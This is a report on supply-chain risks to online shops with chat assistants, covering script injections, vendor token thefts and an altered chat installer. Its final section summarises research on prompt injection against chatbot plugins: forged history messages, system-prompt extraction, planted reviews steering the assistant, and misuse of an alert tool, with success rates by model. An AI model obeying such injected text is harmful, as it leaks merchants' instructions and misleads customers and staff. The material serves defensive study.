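Helme first saw the code in the BBC's snippet at 04:21. The last clean copy on record dates from 02:21, so someone altered the snippet in those two hours. Someone changed Zoom's snippet at 11:20. A mass clean-up began at about 20:40, and at 20:56 Report URI still found the code in 169 snippets. By 21:52 it remained only in the snippet belonging to the British telecoms company TalkTalk.

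The malicious code was almost completely removed about 17.5 hours after it was first seen, but few sites can have served it for that long. Zoom's snippet was malicious for at most ten and a half hours. The snippet from Smartsheet, which makes project-management software, was clean again before the attacker put back a better-hidden version of the code, so the attacker still had access after at least one repair.

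Once the clean-up started, nearly every altered snippet was clean within about 70 minutes. The organisations did not each have to find and fix the problem, because the vendor could repair their sites together through the same central control that had let one attacker reach so many of them. After the Polyfill attack, there was no honest vendor left to make such a repair.

#### How many sites, and how many people

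Report URI examined 1,611 Optimizely snippets and found the code in 188 of them, belonging to 178 organisations. The organisations included CNN, Salesforce, IKEA, HSBC, Air France-KLM and Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency. According to Greig, 32 of the sites were in finance or banking. Optimizely's own website and login page also carried the code.

The share is just under 12%, but it is not an estimate for all of Optimizely's customers. Report URI found most of the snippets through its own crawl data and could check only those it found in time, so it thinks the true number is higher. This method probably also picks up well-known sites more often than small shops.

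The sites on the list served malicious code, but that does not mean that anyone broke into the sites themselves. The security company Cynet, whose software had separately flagged browsers connecting to the attacker's server, also made this point, according to The Hacker News. Being on the list also does not mean that a site's customers lost anything. ABC News' *Optimizely reports 'security incident' that involved malware in customer's digital products* (2026) reported the next day that Zoom had turned Optimizely off as a precaution and said it had not identified any effect on customer data. IKEA was still investigating.

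The only theft anyone has traced so far is of at least $7,000 in cryptocurrency. The sum is small next to the list of victims, and it includes only what investigators can see. Cryptocurrency payments appear on a public ledger, so Report URI could follow money to the attacker's wallets. It has no equivalent way to count stolen cards, cookies or screenshots, or infected phones.

#### Norwegian's 5,000 customers

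The best indication of how many cards were at risk comes from the airline Norwegian, which has not named Optimizely. On 19 November, it told about 5,000 customers to block their payment cards. B.T.'s *Norwegian beder 5000 kunder om at spærre betalingskort efter cyberangreb* (2026) quotes the airline's press officer, Eline Hyggen Skari, as saying that an attack on an external IT supplier had put malicious code on some of Norwegian's websites on Monday afternoon and evening. Card numbers, expiry dates and security codes that customers used during those hours may have leaked.

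The link to Optimizely is well supported but unconfirmed. Troy Hunt, who runs the breach-notification service Have I Been Pwned, treats Norwegian's notice as part of the Optimizely attack in *Weekly Update 531* (2026) and criticises the airline for not naming the supplier. The date and hours in the notice match those of the attack. Ghostery's *norwegian.com*, a record of the trackers on the airline's site, also shows Optimizely on about 26% of its pages before the attack.

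According to *Norwegian data breach* (Pedersen, 2026), Norwegian's app and its own servers were unaffected, and the airline switched off the affected technology and reported the incident to Norway's data-protection authority. The 5,000 are people whose cards may have been exposed, and the airline has not said how many suffered fraud. Even so, that figure covers one company for part of one day, which suggests that the $7,000 leaves out most of the possible harm.

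Hogue-Spears told Greig that the skimmer could read forms the affected sites had built themselves but could not reach a payment company's iframe. In his view, a merchant with its own card form should treat every card entered while the skimmer was running on that page as exposed. Identifying those cards requires knowing which pages loaded the snippet and for how long, and a small shop may have no record of either.

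Optimizely published a notice early on Tuesday and said it had contacted customers directly, but Norwegian didn't learn of the incident until Wednesday. By then the code had been gone for more than a day. The airline warned its passengers within about a day of finding out. Norwegian still heard much sooner than Delta, which had waited five and a half months to hear from [24]7.ai.

#### What Optimizely has said about the cause

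When Helme published the analysis on the evening of the attack, Report URI did not know how anyone had gained write access to so many unrelated projects. Helme wrote that this was "for Optimizely to explain".

Optimizely posted its notice a little over two hours later, at 01:02 UTC on 17 November. The company said an intruder had used a flaw in its Experimentation product to put malicious code into some customers' projects. It also said it had fixed the flaw, removed the code, secured the affected user accounts and added protections against unauthorised code. The Hacker News pointed out that the notice did not cover how the flaw worked, how many projects the attacker had changed, whether the attacker still had any access or what customers should do.

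Later that day, Optimizely gave a more specific explanation and said the attacker had used a flaw in signup, according to *Optimizely Says Attacker Used A Signup Flaw To Inject Malware* (Southern, 2026) and *Optimizely Script Hijack* (Touil, 2026). If this is right, the weakness lay in how Optimizely's own system created or checked accounts. The customers had probably done nothing wrong, and a stronger dashboard password would probably not have helped them.

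#### The same attacker and other vendors

The attacker had used other vendors' scripts before Optimizely's. Helme traces the attacker's code to Turkish websites in September, where it arrived in a script that site owners had installed to improve their search rankings. Between 13 and 16 November it appeared in scripts from Kissmetrics, StorifyMe and Minute Media, on sites including the German newspaper *FAZ*, the *Sydney Morning Herald* and the furniture shop vidaXL.

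These companies sell different products, from customer analytics to sports video. The attacker seems to have cared much more about how many pages a script could reach than about what the script was for. A popular chat widget would suit such an attacker equally well.

### How the routes compare

A merchant checking for trouble would have needed to look in a different place in each case, as the table shows.

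| How the attacker gained control | Cases | What the attacker could change | What still looked normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The domain got a new owner | Polyfill, 2024 | Everything the script's address delivered | The link in the site's pages |
| Tampering with the vendor's delivery | AppsFlyer, March 2026; Okendo Reviews, May 2026; OptinMonster and two sister products, June 2026 | The file on its way to the browser | The link in the page and the merchant's settings with the vendor |
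| A flaw in the vendor's customer accounts | Optimizely, November 2026 | The merchant's own custom code | The link, the vendor's certificate and the vendor's part of the script |

The Optimizely attack is the only one of these that a merchant might have spotted without technical tools. The attacker's code was in a field of the merchant's own dashboard, so someone who opened the settings that afternoon could probably have seen text that nobody at the company had written. Few people would think to look unless the vendor sent an alert whenever the field changed.

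Two outside security companies, Sansec and Report URI, publicly warned about Polyfill and Optimizely. Both study scripts across many websites and sell protection against this kind of attack, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. Helme's post promotes Report URI's product and claims that a suitable CSP could have blocked key parts of the attack. But other companies support Report URI's main facts. Optimizely confirmed the injection, Cynet captured the code on CNN's and Zoom's pages, and the security company Hudson Rock backed up the findings, according to Greig.

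The attack on Optimizely's customers lasted less than a day, while the altered Inbenta script was in use for about 19 weeks. The Optimizely attack may have been shorter partly because more companies now monitor scripts. Its scale probably mattered too, since changing the BBC's, CNN's and Zoom's pages on the same day is likely to attract attention. The attacker at Inbenta had altered only one client's script.

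Researchers who examine scripts can find malicious code without waiting for a bank to notice fraud. If a vendor sends the same file to every client, monitoring that file on larger sites also helps small shops. But Optimizely's snippets differ between customers, so if the attacker had altered only those of a few little-known shops, the malicious code might have stayed there much longer.

### Which of these routes lead to chat vendors?

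Attackers have already tampered with a script at one chat company, Inbenta, and the same attack is still possible with today's widgets. The sale of a domain or flaws in customer accounts could also put chat vendors at risk, but this is an inference from how the widgets work.

Chatbot scripts seem quite likely to change owners, because the market is young and some vendors will presumably sell up or close. Whoever buys a vendor gets control of its script. If a vendor closes and lets its domain lapse, a stranger may be able to register the domain, and any shop that still has the old code in its pages will then load whatever the stranger puts there.

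Kaya and colleagues' spot check showed that merchants leave dead widgets in place, although most of the broken chatbots it found did not depend on a vendor's server. A merchant who has not noticed that the chat stopped working is unlikely to notice that the vendor's domain has a new owner.

Whether the Optimizely route would work through a chat assistant depends on the product. A merchant normally sets up the assistant in the vendor's dashboard, choosing its colours, greeting and source documents. If the dashboard also accepts custom code, and the widget runs that code in the shop's page, anyone who can change the settings can do what Optimizely's attacker did. Custom code that runs only inside a chat frame from the vendor's origin would expose the conversation but not the rest of the page. Merchants would need to ask the vendor how their widget handles custom code, or test it.

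An attacker may still be able to add malicious code to a shop's site even if the chat vendor's dashboard accepts no code. Many sites load their chat widget through a tag manager, a service that lets marketing staff add scripts to a site from one control panel. These services normally let users type in code to run on the site. An intruder in the shop's tag manager account could therefore add malicious code without involving the chat vendor, which would have no reason to notice.

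## What happens when a vendor's keys and stored data are stolen?

Someone who steals a chat vendor's keys can copy a merchant's customer records without touching the shop's pages. In August 2025 an attacker did this through Drift, an AI chatbot, and took data from hundreds of the companies that used it. Two breaches in the autumn of 2026 brought the same problem to online shops. One was at Ribon and the other was at Gorgias, which sells shops an AI agent that answers their customers.

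### Why an assistant holds keys

An assistant needs the shop's order records to say where a parcel is, and small merchants usually keep these on an e-commerce platform such as Shopify or BigCommerce. Merchants often connect other systems too. The customer database shows staff who is writing, an email account lets the conversation continue after the customer closes the page, and a support desk turns an unresolved chat into a ticket.

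Gorgias's own fault notices suggest how much access a vendor can have to a shop's systems. Pingoru's *AI agent replies might refer to stale Shopify information* (2025) reproduces a notice about a fault in November 2025, during which Gorgias's AI agent could give shoppers answers that missed their latest orders. The agent evidently works from a copy of the shop's order data that Gorgias keeps up to date. Another notice, in Pingoru's *Shopify degraded performance* (2026), mentions actions that the agent performs in Shopify, so it can make changes in the shop as well as read its data.

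The vendor gets access to the shop's data with an access token instead of the merchant's password. When the merchant installs the vendor's app, the platform lists the permissions the app requests, such as reading orders or editing customer details, and the merchant approves them with a click. The platform then issues the token, a long string of characters that the vendor stores on its own servers and sends with each request. The platform checks that the token is valid and that its permissions cover the request, but it usually does not check who sent it.

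Anyone who copies the token can therefore do whatever the vendor could do. A strong password and a login code sent to the merchant's phone do not prevent this, because the token bypasses the merchant's login. Some tokens expire within hours, but the vendor then normally also holds a refresh token, which it can exchange for new ones. Others last until somebody removes the app. The assistant has to work while the merchant is asleep, so its access cannot depend on anyone being there to approve it.

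Permissions also tend to cover a whole class of records. The assistant needs access to only one order at a time, but its token normally gives access to every order the shop has taken.

### From a code account to 700 organisations

Drift's chatbot talked to visitors on company websites and passed likely buyers to the sales staff. Salesloft, which makes sales software, bought Drift in 2024. Drift's users were mostly businesses selling to other businesses, but they connected the chatbot in much the same way as a shop connects an assistant. They usually linked it to Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records. Other connections included Slack, Google Workspace, Amazon and Microsoft cloud services, and OpenAI (Krebs on Security, 2025).

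The break-in began at GitHub, where Salesloft's programmers kept their code. The Record's *Salesloft* quotes the company's findings from an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. Between March and June 2025, an intruder had access to a Salesloft GitHub account, downloaded code from several projects, added a guest user and set up automated jobs. The intruder also explored the systems that ran Salesloft's and Drift's products. At some point they got into Drift's part of Amazon's cloud and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services.

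Google published the first detailed account of the thefts, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which dates them from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker used the tokens to send Salesforce queries that appeared to come from Drift. The attacker first counted the records of each type and then exported them, including customer accounts, possible sales, users and support cases. The attacker later deleted the query jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived, so victims could still check what had been taken.

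As well as accessing Salesforce, the attacker used tokens for Drift's email feature on 9 August to read mail in what Google called a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

Austin Larsen of Google said over 700 organisations were potentially affected, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. In September he told The Record that there were at least 700 victims and that the total could grow because other connections were also at risk. Salesforce referred only to a "small number of customers", which may be true as a share of its enormous customer base. But 700 would be a large share of Salesloft's customers, about one in seven, since the company claimed more than 5,000 across all its products.

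The victims included Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products. Their defences made little difference because the keys were on Drift's servers and the records were on Salesforce's.

### Why support records contained more keys

Most of the stolen material came from support tickets. Much of it was names, business email addresses and phone numbers, which have modest value. But people who report a technical fault often paste in a log file, a password or a token so support staff can reproduce the problem, and the text stays in the ticket after the fault is fixed. Several victims told their customers to treat anything they had shared this way as compromised.

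The attacker apparently most wanted passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a company that stores business data. Larsen and colleagues saw the attacker searching the stolen data for them. A key in one ticket could open the systems of a company that had never used Drift, though how often that happened is unclear. In late August, only days after the thefts came to light, Mandiant told CyberScoop that it had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials in its current investigations.

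A lamp shop's support tickets are more likely to contain customer details than cloud keys. Customers may send an address, an order number, a photograph of a damaged parcel with the label showing, and occasionally a card number the shop didn't ask for. A fraudster could also use the conversation itself to impersonate the shop convincingly, for example by calling a customer about the lamp that arrived broken on Tuesday and the refund the shop promised.

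### A warning that grew

Salesloft first warned customers on 19 or 20 August, depending on the report. It asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security points out, did not tell them about the stolen tokens. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. The attacks then stopped, according to Google.

Salesloft also said, wrongly, that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August Google advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised, and Salesforce blocked Drift from its own services, including Slack.

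The mistake probably left some keys working for longer than necessary. Athos Commerce, an e-commerce software company, describes its own case in *Security Notification Regarding Third-Party Integration*. Drift had a key to the company's support tickets, and someone may have used it between 13 and 18 August. Athos Commerce learned this from its support-desk vendor on 27 August and only then had the key cancelled, a week after the Salesforce tokens had stopped working.

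Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September. It called the shutdown temporary but did not know when the product would return, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought Salesloft would probably have to rename Drift. The main Salesloft product, which Mandiant found to be separate and unharmed, was reconnected to Salesforce two days later.

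When it published its findings, Salesloft did not explain how the intruder got into the GitHub account, how access to code led to access to Drift's cloud, or why the tokens were there. Tyler McLellan of Google had said that a single stolen token gave access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift, but Salesloft did not describe the design that made this possible. A merchant choosing a chat vendor can ask how the vendor stores tokens and who can reach them, but without these details the Drift case does not show which answers would have been good enough.

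### Gorgias and Ribon

On 10 November 2026 Gorgias told Commerce, the parent company of BigCommerce, that it had had a security incident. *Security Notice* (2026), Commerce's announcement to merchants, says that Gorgias's compromised systems held access tokens for merchants' stores. At Gorgias's request, Commerce uninstalled the Gorgias app from its merchants' stores, which cancelled the tokens. Merchants who wanted the service back had to reinstall the app and get a new token.

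Someone read some merchants' support data, and Gorgias was contacting those merchants. Commerce does not report that anyone used the tokens to enter a store. It told merchants to look for unexpected access or changes, and warned that criminals might use customers' contact details or conversations to deceive people.

This breach resembles the risk that a shop takes on with an AI assistant more closely than any other so far. The vendor serves shops, offers an AI agent, and kept customers' conversations and the keys to merchants' stores in systems that an intruder reached. However, nothing in Commerce's account suggests that the AI agent played any part in the breach.

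Ribon, which makes apps for BigCommerce stores, was breached two months earlier. Arghire (2026), in *BigCommerce Data Stolen via Ribon Apps Hack*, reports that attackers used a single key, Ribon's BigCommerce application key, both to steal customer data and to inject scripts into storefronts. The data included names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses, according to Gonzales (2026), in *BigCommerce Data Breach*.

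One of the affected shops was Master of Malt, a British drinks retailer. Citing reporting by The Register, Heaton (2026) recounts in *Master of Malt was not hacked* that the attackers read its customers' details between 13 and 17 September. The retailer said the attackers did not get passwords or payment details, which it keeps in a separate system. It learned of the theft from BigCommerce, which removed the app the same day.

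In its own statement, on the same page as the Gorgias notice, Commerce does not name Ribon. It says it confirmed on 17 September that keys belonging to Be A Part Of, a developer that is part of the software company Fastr, had been compromised. The date and description fit, so this is probably the same breach. Commerce stressed that its own platform was not breached and that only merchants who had installed one of the developer's apps could be affected, but it did not say how many shops that was. The Register asked for the number and had received no answer when it published.

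Ribon's key gave permission both to read customer records and to change the shop's pages. An attacker with the key could therefore take data the shop already held and also add a script to copy what customers typed, as the altered Inbenta script did at Ticketmaster. A merchant who hears that an app's key has been stolen needs to ask about both permissions, because a report of stolen "customer data" may not cover changes to the pages.

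The second danger had already affected a BigCommerce merchant in 2024, when attackers compromised an app called FreshClicks and used it to put card-stealing code on the site of ZAGG, which sells phone accessories. SC Media's *Third-party breach compromises ZAGG customers' credit card info* reports that the code took names, addresses and card details from shoppers between 26 October and 7 November.

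A thief can also use a stolen token to move money. Disputifier, an app vendor, told its customers in *Security incident 1/9/26 newsroom* (2026) that someone had obtained access tokens for some of their Shopify stores and made unauthorised refunds at a handful of them. Disputifier repaid the merchants. An assistant that can issue refunds needs a token that permits them, so a thief who stole that token could issue refunds directly, without having to manipulate the assistant.

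### Comm100: altering the program that staff use

An older attack on a chat vendor used the vendor's own software rather than the shop's pages or tokens. Comm100, a Canadian company, supplied live chat and a Windows program that its clients' staff used to answer customers. In late September 2022, attackers put a hidden remote-control tool into the program's installer. Staff could download the altered installer from Comm100's own website, and it carried the company's valid digital signature.

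The security company CrowdStrike, whose software detected the attack, found the installer at industrial, healthcare, technology, manufacturing, insurance and telecommunications organisations in North America and Europe. It said the attack lasted from at least 27 September until the morning of 29 September, and had moderate confidence that the attackers were linked to China. Comm100 then released a clean version.

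An attacker who controls a chat worker's computer may be able to see every conversation the worker can open, and much else on the machine. Limiting what the vendor's token can access would not help, since the attacker can act through the worker's own login. A merchant that replaces human agents with an AI assistant has fewer such computers to protect. But someone still has to log in to read transcripts and take over difficult conversations, and in a small shop that person may use the same computer for banking.

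### What the customer's browser cannot see

CSP and SRI, the browser controls that the ICO discussed in the Ticketmaster case, cannot stop data from leaving through the vendor's or the platform's servers, as the table shows.

| What the attacker did | The path of the stolen data | Could a control in the customer's browser intervene? |
|---|---|---|
| Exported Salesforce records with Drift's tokens | Salesforce's servers to the attacker | No |
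| Read support data held by Gorgias | Gorgias's servers to the attacker | No |
| Read customer records with Ribon's key | BigCommerce's servers to the attacker | No |
| Injected scripts into storefronts with Ribon's key | Potentially, the customer's browser to the attacker | Possibly |
| Altered Comm100's program for chat staff | The staff member's computer to the attacker | No |

The Drift thefts did not require anyone to be visiting a victim's website, so even a flawless CSP would not have protected a merchant's records. Putting the chat in an iframe or keeping it off the checkout page would not have helped either, though both are sensible precautions against an altered script.

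Evidence of this kind of theft is in the logs of the service that holds the records. Larsen and colleagues advised Drift's customers to search Salesforce's logs for unusual activity by the account Drift used. The theft is hard to spot because the attacker uses a genuine token and makes the same type of request as the vendor. Joshua Wright of the security company Counter Hack, quoted by Krebs on Security, says such attacks often go unnoticed because the intruder uses only access that somebody has already granted.

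Platforms have the same difficulty. Commerce told merchants affected by the Fastr compromise that it had limited ability to tell an app's legitimate actions from the attacker's. A large export at an odd hour might stand out, but a support app that copies all of a shop's orders to keep its AI agent up to date routinely makes large requests.

### Narrower permissions

If theft is hard to spot, it makes sense to reduce what a thief could get. The platform limits each token to the actions its permissions allow, no matter who holds it. An assistant that reports delivery dates needs permission to read orders, but not to edit the shop's pages, export the customer list or issue refunds.

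Athos Commerce's breach offers some evidence that restricting a vendor's key limits the damage when it is stolen. Drift's key gave only limited access to Athos's support tickets, so the attacker could not use it to reach the company's other systems. This evidence is modest, because the company was describing its own breach and support tickets can be sensitive. At Master of Malt, a similar separation kept the stolen key from opening the system that held the company's passwords and payment details.

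Merchants have less control over permissions than the advice implies. Vendors write the list, and often the merchant can only accept all of it or go without the app. Heaton, whose firm sells security advice, notes that many apps ask for more access than they need and suggests narrowing it where the platform allows it. But an assistant that does more also needs more access. A merchant who wants it to change addresses and process returns has to grant permission for both, and a thief or anyone who can mislead the assistant through the chat box can then use that permission.

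### Shorter retention

A thief who gets into a vendor's archive can take only what the vendor has kept. Suppose the lamp shop has 500 chats a month. If the vendor keeps them for three years, a thief could take 18,000 conversations. If it deletes them after three months, the thief could take 1,500, and most of those customers would still remember the purchase if they got a suspicious call about it.

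Vendors have reasons to keep more conversations, which help them improve their products and, in large collections, can become products themselves. A Gorgias press release promotes a report based on more than 350 million shopping conversations from over 16,000 brands, or about 20,000 per brand. Merchants also want records because returns and card disputes can arrive months after a sale.

The merchant should find out where all the copies of its data are before relying on a deletion setting, because deleting a chat from the vendor's dashboard may leave another copy with the model provider. In the Drift breach, most of the stolen records were in the victims' own Salesforce accounts, so a short retention period at Drift would have done little to protect them. Removing passwords and keys from old tickets would have kept the most valuable data from the attacker.

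Companies other than chat vendors also keep such data. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers grab dm shoppers' personal data through Bazaarvoice breach* that a breach at Bazaarvoice, which runs product reviews, exposed the names, email addresses and order details of customers of two retailers, dm and Noel Leeming. Keeping chats for less time reduces a shop's exposure only slightly if three other apps keep copies of every order.

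### Removing connections and cancelling tokens

Unused connections carry the same risk as active ones but bring no benefit. According to Heaton, they accumulate when a trial ends, a colleague leaves or a better tool replaces an old one and nobody disconnects the app, so its key keeps working.

Chat assistants seem especially prone to this, since Kaya and colleagues found many broken ones still in place. A merchant who notices that a chat box has stopped working may delete the pasted script and assume nothing else is needed. This removes the vendor's code from the page, but it does not cancel a token that the vendor holds for the order system. The merchant has to cancel the token separately, in the platform's list of installed apps or wherever it was issued. Cancelling it does not delete the conversations and order records that the vendor has already copied.

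When a vendor is breached, the thief can keep reading data until someone cancels the stolen keys. The attacker could use Drift's Salesforce tokens for at least ten days, and the theft ended when Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled them all. Commerce was able to cut off access for Gorgias's merchants by uninstalling a single app, without waiting for each merchant to read an email and act on it. This is a considerable advantage of connecting an assistant through a platform's app store, at least for a merchant with no security staff.

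Cancelling stolen credentials does not recover data that has already been copied. In March 2026, the shop Nickey Kehoe found that someone had sent an unauthorised email from its account with the email-marketing company Klaviyo and exported its customers' information. The shop removed the compromised login details within 24 hours, according to its *Notice of Data Security Incident*, but the export had already taken place. If a stolen token allows bulk export, a one-day response can be too late. A token that can read only one order at a time would slow a thief down.

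Cancelling a token also breaks whatever depends on it. Commerce warned that removing Gorgias might interrupt merchants' customer support until they reconnected. But support can fall back on email for a few days, so once the vendor has confirmed that an intruder reached the system where it keeps tokens, the interruption is a smaller risk than waiting for proof that a particular store was affected, which a merchant might be tempted to do in the busy weeks before Christmas.

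Some merchants connected the assistant by creating a key in another service and pasting it into the vendor's settings, and they have no platform that can cancel that key for them. Salesloft could replace the keys it managed centrally, but customers who had pasted in their own had to cancel each one at the service that issued it. These merchants need their own list of keys before a breach, because the vendor's dashboard may be offline afterward.

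## What does the language model add to the risk?

None of the breaches described so far depended on a language model. Adding one gives the shop a program that reads text from strangers, and that text partly determines what the program does next.

Researchers have exploited this in shop and support assistants many times. There is much less public evidence that criminals have done so. The best-documented real attack on a support assistant, which hit Instagram accounts in the spring of 2026, exploited a missing check in ordinary code.

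### How prompt injection works

An ordinary program keeps its instructions separate from the data it handles. If the lamp shop's order system is properly written, nothing a customer types into the name field can change what the system does. But a language model receives the merchant's instructions, the customer's words and everything else as one sequence of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish commands from information.

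In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the chat box. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves text where the assistant will later read it, such as in a product review, and the person chatting is an innocent customer.

The main defence inside the model is the instruction hierarchy. Each message is labelled as coming from the developer (here, whoever set up the assistant), the user, the assistant itself or a tool. Model makers train the model on conversations in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions and the right response is to refuse. The developer ranks highest because they are responsible for the assistant and know what it is for, while anyone can type into a chat box or post a review. Retrieved web pages need no authority, but visitors need some so that the assistant can answer their questions.

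This training works only if the labels are correct. The chat software applies them, and the model can't check them. If the software labels a stranger's text as the developer's, the training makes the model more likely to obey the stranger.

### How the plugin study chose its sites

Kaya and colleagues looked for this kind of mistake in 17 chatbot plugins, seven for WordPress and ten commercial. To find the WordPress plugins, they searched the WordPress marketplace and got 116 results. They dropped plugins that had fewer than 50 installations, did not use a language model for chat, or that they could not run or customise. They found the commercial plugins through search engines and comparison articles, leaving out three that offered no free or short-term subscription.

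Each plugin leaves a recognisable trace in a page's code. The researchers searched for these traces in the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive that covered 38.3 million domains, and found them on 10,417 sites. The count had risen to 17,474 by April 2025, partly because it included two plugins that have no figure for August 2024. Those two account for about 1,200 of the increase.

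The spot check found no working assistant on many of these sites. In automated checks of three popular plugins, 76%, 53% and 96% of the chatbots worked, so the site counts overstate how many assistants an attacker could reach.

### Conversations that a visitor could rewrite

None of the eight plugins that keep earlier messages in the visitor's browser checked whether the history had been altered. A visitor with some technical skill could rewrite what the assistant had said earlier and, in seven of the eight, could also add messages labelled as the developer's. About 8,000 of the 10,417 sites used one of these plugins.

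The researchers tested the flaw on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin. They tried to get each chatbot to reveal its standing instructions. Simply asking worked on 1% of the sites, forged developer messages on 56%, and forged assistant messages on 55%. In all, the researchers obtained instructions from 219 sites.

The leaked instructions were mostly harmless, since 76% were minor variations on published templates. But forged messages worked on real websites in the test, and merchants would have had trouble noticing because the affected plugins' dashboards gave no sign that anyone had altered a conversation.

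### Reviews that reach the model

Fifteen of the plugins can collect text from the merchant's website, and they take everything visible on a page without separating what the shop wrote from what customers wrote. If the lamp shop shows reviews under each lamp, a stranger's review can enter the same database as the shop's returns policy. It stays there and can affect the assistant's answers to every later customer who asks about that lamp.

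Seven plugins then label the retrieved text as coming from the developer, which gives a review the same authority as the merchant's instructions. Only two of the fifteen plugins show the merchant which passages the assistant retrieved. With the others, a merchant who sees a strange answer in the log cannot easily trace it to the review that caused it.

To find out how common this exposure already is, Kaya and colleagues randomly picked 100 online shops with a working chatbot from the most popular plugin. Of these, 36 displayed customer reviews on their product pages. The researchers asked each of the 36 chatbots about customers' complaints, and 13 gave details that could only have come from reviews.

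The study's estimate that about 13% of e-commerce sites are exposed comes from 13 shops in a sample of 100 that used the same plugin. With a sample that small, the true share among that plugin's shops could plausibly be from 7% to 21%, and other plugins may differ. The researchers think 13% is too low because they asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss customers. The 13 shops had left a way in, but that doesn't mean they had been attacked. The researchers planted nothing and do not report finding a malicious review.

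### What the experiments found

The researchers measured the effect of these flaws on a simulated shop assistant, using 35 product pages from Nalgene, a maker of reusable water bottles. They tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and ran each combination of settings ten times.

For direct injection, the attacker had three possible goals. The first was to make the assistant reveal its standing instructions. The second was to make it write a computer program, as an example of using the merchant's paid account for unrelated work. The third was to misuse a tool that alerts staff on Slack, a workplace chat service, when a customer mentions certain topics. This attack succeeded if the assistant posted a web address the attacker chose in a channel that the whole company reads, where it could serve as a phishing link.

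The researchers also compared three sets of standing instructions, based on those they found on live sites. The loose version describes a helpful sales agent. The strict version forbids work outside that role, and the third adds an explicit ban on programming. The table gives the average success rate across all eleven models.

| Attacker's goal | How the attack arrived | Loose instructions | Strict instructions | Strict, with programming banned |
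|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the standing instructions | Visitor's own message | 28% | 0% | 1% |
| Reveal the standing instructions | Forged assistant message | 41% | 38% | 42% |
| Write a program | Visitor's own message | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Write a program | Forged assistant message | 59% | 38% | 15% |
| Misuse the alert tool | Visitor's own message | 37% | 38% | 37% |
| Misuse the alert tool | Forged assistant message | 48% | 67% | 71% |

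Forged developer messages were possible only with the five OpenAI models. With these messages, the models produced a program in 98% of attempts under loose instructions, 62% under strict ones and 24% when the instructions banned programming.

Kaya and colleagues conclude that altering the conversation history makes attacks three to eight times as successful. That range fits the programming attacks better than the attacks on the tool, where a forged assistant message less than doubled the success rate. Those attacks often worked without forgery.

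The models behind these averages differed widely. When the attack on the tool came in the visitor's own message, all three Google models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku failed every time. The other seven models failed at most twice in ten attempts. A merchant's exposure could therefore change greatly if the vendor switched models, which a vendor can do without changing the widget.

Anthropic's models were better than the others at keeping their instructions private and refusing to write programs, while OpenAI's were better at resisting misuse of the tool. Claude Sonnet 4 never misused the tool when the attack came in the visitor's own message, but always did after a forged assistant message. All eleven models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to the models vendors use now.

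In the indirect test, a customer asked about a product after an attacker had planted a review on its page. The review was meant to make the assistant search the web for a rival brand and show the customer links to it. On average, the attack worked in 28% to 41% of attempts when the software added the retrieved text to the developer's instructions, as several plugins do, and in 6% to 13% when it labelled the text as a tool's output.

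More advanced models were sometimes more vulnerable. With the review's text added to the developer's instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 followed it in 70% to 90% of attempts, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini never did. Kaya and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at following instructions, including an attacker's.

### Why strict instructions did not protect the tool

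Strict instructions stopped the assistant from carrying out off-task requests that arrived in the normal way, but they made no difference to misuse of its alert tool. This is probably because a rule against unrelated work gives the model a reason to refuse to write a program, but not to refuse to send an alert, which is part of its job. The attacker changes only what the alert contains and where it goes.

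The plugin keeps the conditions for using each tool in a separate block of instructions, and the researchers used the vendor's default wording with minor changes. They found that tightening the general instructions did little to protect this block, which needs its own safeguards.

The vendor could also protect the tool through code, not just wording. The vendor's server runs the tool, so its code could fix the Slack channel and reject any other, even if an attacker persuaded the model to name one. The same approach suits the lamp shop's order lookup. The server could return only the logged-in customer's orders, no matter whose order the model requests.

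Few of the assistants in the study had tools. The most popular plugin introduced them in February 2025, and by April the researchers could see active tools on 144 of its chatbots, or about 2% of the roughly 7,600 sites that used it. Web search and appointment booking were the most common ready-made tools. But 42 of the chatbots had tools made by the site's own developers, and the tools' descriptions suggested that they could look up orders, access databases, recover passwords and write emails. These would be more valuable to an attacker than a Slack alert. The researchers did not test them because that could have changed real data.

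### What the vendors fixed

Kaya and colleagues told all eight affected vendors about the history flaw in October 2024. Four replied within three days. By December, the vendor of the most popular plugin had moved conversation histories to its own servers and adopted stricter templates. That plugin was on about 4,000 sites in August 2024, so the fix covered roughly half of the affected sites without the merchants having to do anything.

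The new templates specifically forbid programming. The researchers think this was probably a response to abuse reported by the vendor's customers, which would mean people were already using shops' chatbots as free programming assistants. The harm is a larger bill for the merchant or vendor.

The most popular WordPress plugin stayed vulnerable. Its developer said some customers' set-ups relied on being able to change messages, and added a log warning for when the software detects a forged message. The other vendors either did not reply or had yet to act. Neither of the two vendors that heard about the problem with reviews had acted on it.

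Vendors can fix the history flaw with established methods. They can store the conversation on a server, or attach a digital signature to each genuine message so that the server can reject forgeries. The researchers built two defences of their own for the remaining problems.

One is a program called UGCBuster, which finds the parts of a page written by customers so that the merchant can keep them out of the assistant's database. It uses the page's structure and a language model to spot signs such as usernames and dates. On 30 pages from ten shops, it found the right sections with one false alarm, at about five cents a page. But an assistant without the reviews cannot tell customers what other buyers thought.

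The other defence uses a language model to rewrite each tool's instructions to include explicit rules against misuse. This cut the success rate of attacks by 40% to 75%. An attack that had worked 50% of the time would still work about 12% to 30% of the time, which is too often for a tool that can issue refunds.

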